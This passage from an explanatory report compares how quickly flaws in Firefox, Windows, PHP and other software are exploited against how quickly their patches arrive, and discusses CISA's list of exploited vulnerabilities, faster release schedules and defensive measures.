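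| Firefox, Anthropic's study | First exploit within an hour of the public fix | Median of 19 days later | About −19 days |
| Windows, Anthropic's study | All eight exploits before the patch reached any managed device | Forced restart on day 11 | Up to about −11 days |
| GitLab, earlier flaw | Alpine Linux attacked from 20 October | 12 October | +8 days |

The Firefox and Windows rows come from experiments, so they show what an attacker with Mythos Preview could have done. The Windows row uses the timetable of Autopatch, a service that updates companies' computers in stages and is probably faster than most. The PHP row comes from a real attack attempt recorded by Amazon's decoy servers. Amazon does not know how the attacker got the details so early.

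Negative windows, in which attackers exploit a flaw before it is disclosed, predate these models. CrowdStrike's annual report, summarised in Express Computer's *2026 Crowdstrike global threat report* (2026), found that in 2025 attackers exploited 42% of vulnerabilities before public disclosure. That must mean 42% of exploited vulnerabilities, since most are never exploited. For flaws exploited after disclosure, defenders have less and less time. According to CrowdStrike's *threat hunting report*, Chinese-linked groups need 24 hours to start using a flaw after someone publishes a working demonstration.

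Official warnings come too late to help much with such flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a public list of vulnerabilities that it knows attackers are using, and many organisations patch those first. CISA added PHP2Shell on 26 October, five days after the fix and nine days after the first recorded attempt. It added the Brotli flaw six days after its fix. CISA has to wait for evidence of attacks before it can list a flaw, so the chance has already reached 100% by the time an entry appears. A defender with a threshold of 10% should act long before that. The list is more useful for catching flaws that people have missed. CISA added the Plex flaws on 20 October, more than two months after the company had fixed them, because attackers were still finding servers without the fix.

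Software makers can shorten the window by releasing fixes more often. Mozilla has moved Firefox's small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. If a fix waits on average half the interval between releases, the average wait falls from about 15 days to between three and four, which is still longer than GLM-5.3 needed. Epoch AI also advises developers not to publish several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Xiao and colleagues would rather reduce the number of flaws, for example by rewriting critical parts of software in languages such as Rust that prevent many memory errors.

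Everyone else has to make an unpatched flaw harder to reach or less damaging. The PHP2Shell attacks that a manufacturer has confirmed all targeted firewall management pages open to the internet, so taking those pages offline would have stopped them without a patch. Website owners could also lower the risk by turning off some PHP functions and limiting request size, though CNews warns that these settings do not replace the update.

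The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* passes on CrowdStrike's advice for the period after a break-in, which is to replace keys and passwords, including those in old backups, after any suspected theft, restrict what cloud accounts can do, and monitor every server, even those that outsiders supposedly can't reach. CrowdStrike sells the monitoring software it recommends, but the rest mostly takes staff time. Because these measures don't depend on knowing which flaw an attacker will use, an organisation can take them before the next successor arrives, and they are useful even if none does.
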